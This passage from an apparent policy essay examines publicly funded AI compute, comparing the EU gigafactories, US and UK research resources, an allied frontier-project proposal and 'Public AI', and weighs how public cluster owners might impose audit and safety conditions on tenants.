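| Seven EU gigafactories, first phase | 220,000 | 22% |
| Solstice, planned by the US Energy Department | about 250,000 | 25% |
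| Seven EU gigafactories, complete | 600,000 | 60% |
| Colossus 2, SpaceXAI | 1.5 million | 150% |

The table omits the US National AI Research Resource because it is not one machine. It gives researchers time on government supercomputers and on capacity that companies contribute. It began as a pilot in 2024 and had supported more than 400 research teams by mid-2025. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads it, set up an operations centre to widen access (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*). UC San Diego and UT Austin will jointly run the centre (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*).

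The sums are small by industry standards. In 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on the resource over six years, which would buy about 0.05 GW at $50 billion per gigawatt. *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) describes a newer programme for ten regional hubs. If the hubs spent all $100 million on data centres at that price, each would get about 200 H100s. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* warns that the number of researchers who need computing and the cost of hardware are both growing faster than public investment.

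The Genesis Mission, which applies AI and government supercomputers to science, is a joint effort of the White House science office, the Energy Department and NSF. Its scale comes mostly from the Energy Department's laboratories. In October 2025 the department announced Solstice, a project with Nvidia and Oracle to build a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each roughly as powerful as two and a half H100s.

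Britain's AI Research Resource serves academics, small companies and the government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. Isambard-AI, its largest machine when it opened in 2025, cost £225 million. That year the government promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030.

The EU has 19 AI factories, which are supercomputing centres with support staff. Small firms and start-ups can use them for free, according to *AI Factories* by EuroHPC JU, the joint body through which the EU and 38 countries buy supercomputers. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the investment in the factories at €2.6 billion, enough for about 0.06 GW at the same price.

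Apertus is an example of a model that a public body can train on such machines. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in 2025 and published its weights, training methods and data sources. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters. The Swiss research programme behind it started with 20 million francs and 10 million chip-hours. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report a similar allocation of over 10 million chip-hours for OpenEuroLLM, a project by 20 European institutions to build open models. A site with a million H100s supplies 10 million chip-hours in ten hours.

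### What Europe's money would buy

The EU is trying to reach a larger scale with its gigafactories, a €30 billion ($34 billion) plan in which private investors would supply €20 billion (DW, 2026). The EU could give each of the four smaller sites up to €100 million in the first phase and €400 million in the second, and each of the three larger sites up to twice as much (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, 2026). That adds up to €5 billion, which member states would match. Only about €1 billion of the EU's money is firm, because the rest depends on the next long-term budget, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026).

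The timetable for the AI gigafactories has already slipped. Bids for the larger sites closed on 3 December 2026, but EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives bidders for the smaller sites until February 2027 so that governments can finish their budgets.

Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the EU may pay up to 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the host countries must at least match that amount. The EU can either pay upfront and own that part of the equipment for at least five years, or promise to buy computing time of the same value. Either way, each public funder gets computing time in proportion to its contribution. If the public share came to a third of the computing power at all seven finished sites, it would be about 200,000 H100 equivalents,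 or 0.2 GW. EuroHPC JU would allocate half of that and the host countries the other half. The EU can give some of its time free to projects that build open frontier models.

The public funders also get vetoes much like those of a golden share. A consortium needs their approval before it changes its ownership, moves critical assets out of the EU, changes the site's strategic purpose or signs a sensitive deal with a foreign customer. None of these vetoes concerns model safety. EuroHPC JU could set safety conditions for the computing hours it allocates, but the private side would sell the other two thirds.

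Some of that capacity may go to the American companies on which Europe wants to depend less. EuroHPC JU's preliminary terms let a consortium sign up a large foreign cloud company as its main customer, and that company would keep operational control of the capacity it rents. KI Bundesverband (2026), Germany's AI industry association, wanted the EU to reject any consortium that such companies dominate. The terms require a European-controlled coordinator, but they also require sites with American chips to follow any US limits on how the chips are used. The US government would therefore have some control over these sites without investing in them.

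### A frontier project among allies

Belfield proposes a much larger pool, in which the United States, allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, and companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI would together build the largest cluster and train frontier models on it. He bases the proposal on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies paid different amounts and got different degrees of access to the technology.

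Governments would probably borrow their shares, and companies and investors would pay the rest in the hope of a profit. The 5 GW site in Belfield's forecast for 2030 would cost $300 billion at Nvidia's latest price. If companies paid half and the United States paid half of the remainder, ten allies splitting the rest would owe $7.5 billion each. Spain could afford that share but not a frontier developer of its own.

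Experienced private contractors would build the cluster and train the models, probably at a single American site that US security agencies would guard. Spreading the work over several countries would be slower. Belfield cites an experiment in which training a small model across separate locations took about twice as long. The partnership would start with a pilot, ordering the next generation of chips in advance, and would build a larger cluster only if the pilot succeeded.

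Members could use the finished model through a central online service or through a licensed body in each country, which would hold a copy of the weights. Belfield compares the second arrangement to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to monitored power stations.

Members would probably not get a vote. Belfield considers unanimity, majority voting and votes weighted by contribution, and expects the US government to avoid all three because it could be blocked or outvoted. It would consult its partners and then decide. Allies would be in much the same position as Amazon at Anthropic, except that they could threaten to leave. The threat would be serious if it came from the Netherlands or Taiwan, because the project would need ASML's machines and TSMC's factories. A country whose only contribution was $7.5 billion would be easier to replace.

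The partnership would gain control over private developers later, when chipmakers would sell their newest chips to it first, and perhaps to nobody else. Companies would then have to join or settle for smaller models. This would give the partnership control over training decisions, which most of the arrangements in earlier sections do not. But the control would come from the limit on chip sales, which a government could impose without building a cluster.

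Belfield ranks the allied project above private and purely national ones for legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse, but below both for feasibility. He concedes that it could reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one. His safety ranking relies on several governments restraining one another, which is hard to reconcile with leaving the final decision to the US government.

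### Open models that public bodies run

Supporters of "Public AI" want public institutions to fund, host and maintain models that anyone can use and adapt. Tan and colleagues point out that open-weight models are free to download but expensive to run for millions of people, and that the company behind a model can stop releasing new versions. They therefore want public money to pay for running and improving models as well as training them. An early example is the Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit that uses donated computing to offer Apertus free of charge.

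| | Allied partnership | Public AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The United States, allies, companies and investors | Public funders, with some donated computing |
| Who trains | Private contractors at one guarded site | Universities, public institutes and non-profits |
| Who gets the model | Members and the bodies they license | Anyone |
| Who decides | Mainly the US government | Many separate institutions |

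Tan and colleagues admit that OpenEuroLLM's models are still unremarkable compared with the best open ones. This is partly because Europe divided its computing among national teams building models for their own languages, and none had enough for a frontier model. Tan and colleagues also accept that open models are often less safe than closed ones. A public body that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, so it gives up control over how people use the model.

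Sceptics say that governments will run AI badly and that companies already offer it cheaply. Tan and colleagues reply that public institutions produced GPS and the Hubble telescope, and that a company can withdraw a free service at any time. Their most practical suggestion is that governments could attach better terms to the money they already spend on AI, because this needs no new computing cluster.

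### When can a tenant leave?

One such term is access for auditors. Tan and colleagues propose making it a condition of public funding, and keeping a copy of each version of a model so that auditors know which one they have tested. A public owner could also require a safety plan before a large training run, protection against theft, or that the tenant use some of its computing hours for safety research.

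Landlords have practical advantages over lenders in enforcing such terms. The operator of a cluster can see how many chips each customer is using and for how long, so a tenant would struggle to hide a large run. A public landlord could also increase penalties gradually, moving a tenant down the queue after one breach and cutting its hours after another. A tenant would find this easier to believe than a lender's threat to demand full repayment. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and water. She found that the arrangements that lasted usually had clear rules on who could use the resource, monitors, and penalties that grew with the offence.

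A tenant with other suppliers can still refuse the terms. Suppose a public site offered a frontier developer 0.2 GW at half the market price of $13.1 billion per gigawatt a year. The developer would save $1.3 billion annually. But if the conditions delayed one major release by a month, Anthropic's sales suggest a loss of about $1.35 billion, so the developer would do slightly better by refusing. Going without the 0.2 GW would matter little to a developer with 5 GW elsewhere.

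SpaceX's position at Anthropic suggests how much compute a landlord needs to bind a developer. Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year to rent Colossus, more than a third of what it was spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so losing those sites on ninety days' notice would be very damaging. At the yearly costs per gigawatt given earlier, $15 billion pays for 1.1 to 1.3 GW. A public landlord would therefore need a little over a gigawatt for each developer it wanted to bind, which would cost $65 billion to $70 billion to build. The public share of Europe's gigafactories would be about a sixth of that, spread over seven sites. Binding five developers would take around 6 GW and $350 billion.

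These figures are rough. The threshold falls when chips are scarce, because even a small site is then hard to replace. The threshold is also much lower for smaller tenants. A university team or a start-up with no other supplier might accept strict conditions in return for a thousand chips. With the compute they have now, public owners can therefore impose conditions mainly on the organisations least able to train a dangerous frontier model.

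A law could apply the same conditions to every large data centre in a country, which tenants could escape only by moving abroad. Belfield suggests a similar approach to domestic regulation, in which governments would let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they reported their training runs and accepted audits. This would cost the state far less than several gigawatts of its own compute, though a state that runs a cluster would have staff who know what an audit should look for.

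### What a small cluster can do

Critics of public compute say that it hands taxpayers' money to chip companies and still trails the frontier. Both criticisms apply to Europe's plan. Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the chips will still come from America. If all €10 billion of public money went on Nvidia equipment, about $8.5 billion would be Nvidia's gross profit. EuroHPC JU may negotiate joint contracts for chips, which could win a discount, and the European Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia's competitors AMD and Qualcomm. The gap in size is harder to close. Meta's Hyperion site should have six times the capacity of all seven gigafactories combined by January 2028, while the target for opening the European sites is mid-2028 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026).

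Some public tasks, including independent testing, don't need frontier scale. If testers used 1 per cent as much computing as a $500 million training run, they would need about 4,600 H100s for a month, fewer chips than Isambard-AI has. Public machines could also solve a problem that Tan and colleagues describe. Outside testers usually reach a model through the developer's own service, so the company can watch their work or cut them off, and the testers often cannot verify that customers get the same version. Testers could avoid this by running the model on a public cluster, but only if the developer gave them the weights, which a law or contract would have to require.

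Much safety research can also be done on modest hardware. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American project, lets researchers examine and alter the inner workings of large open models on shared machines. The best open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so this research can stay fairly current. But some dangers may appear only in stronger models that developers have not released, and researchers would need the developers' cooperation to study those.

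Running an open model makes a government less dependent on its suppliers, but few governments buy enough to have the bargaining power to influence what a developer trains. France has promised to order €100 million of computing capacity for its public administrations, according to Agence Europe. In October, Anthropic's revenue was running at about that much every twelve hours. Governments would have more influence if they bought together. Eighteen EU countries have already agreed to buy gigafactory time jointly, and they could buy access to frontier models in the same way, with independent testing as a condition of the contract.
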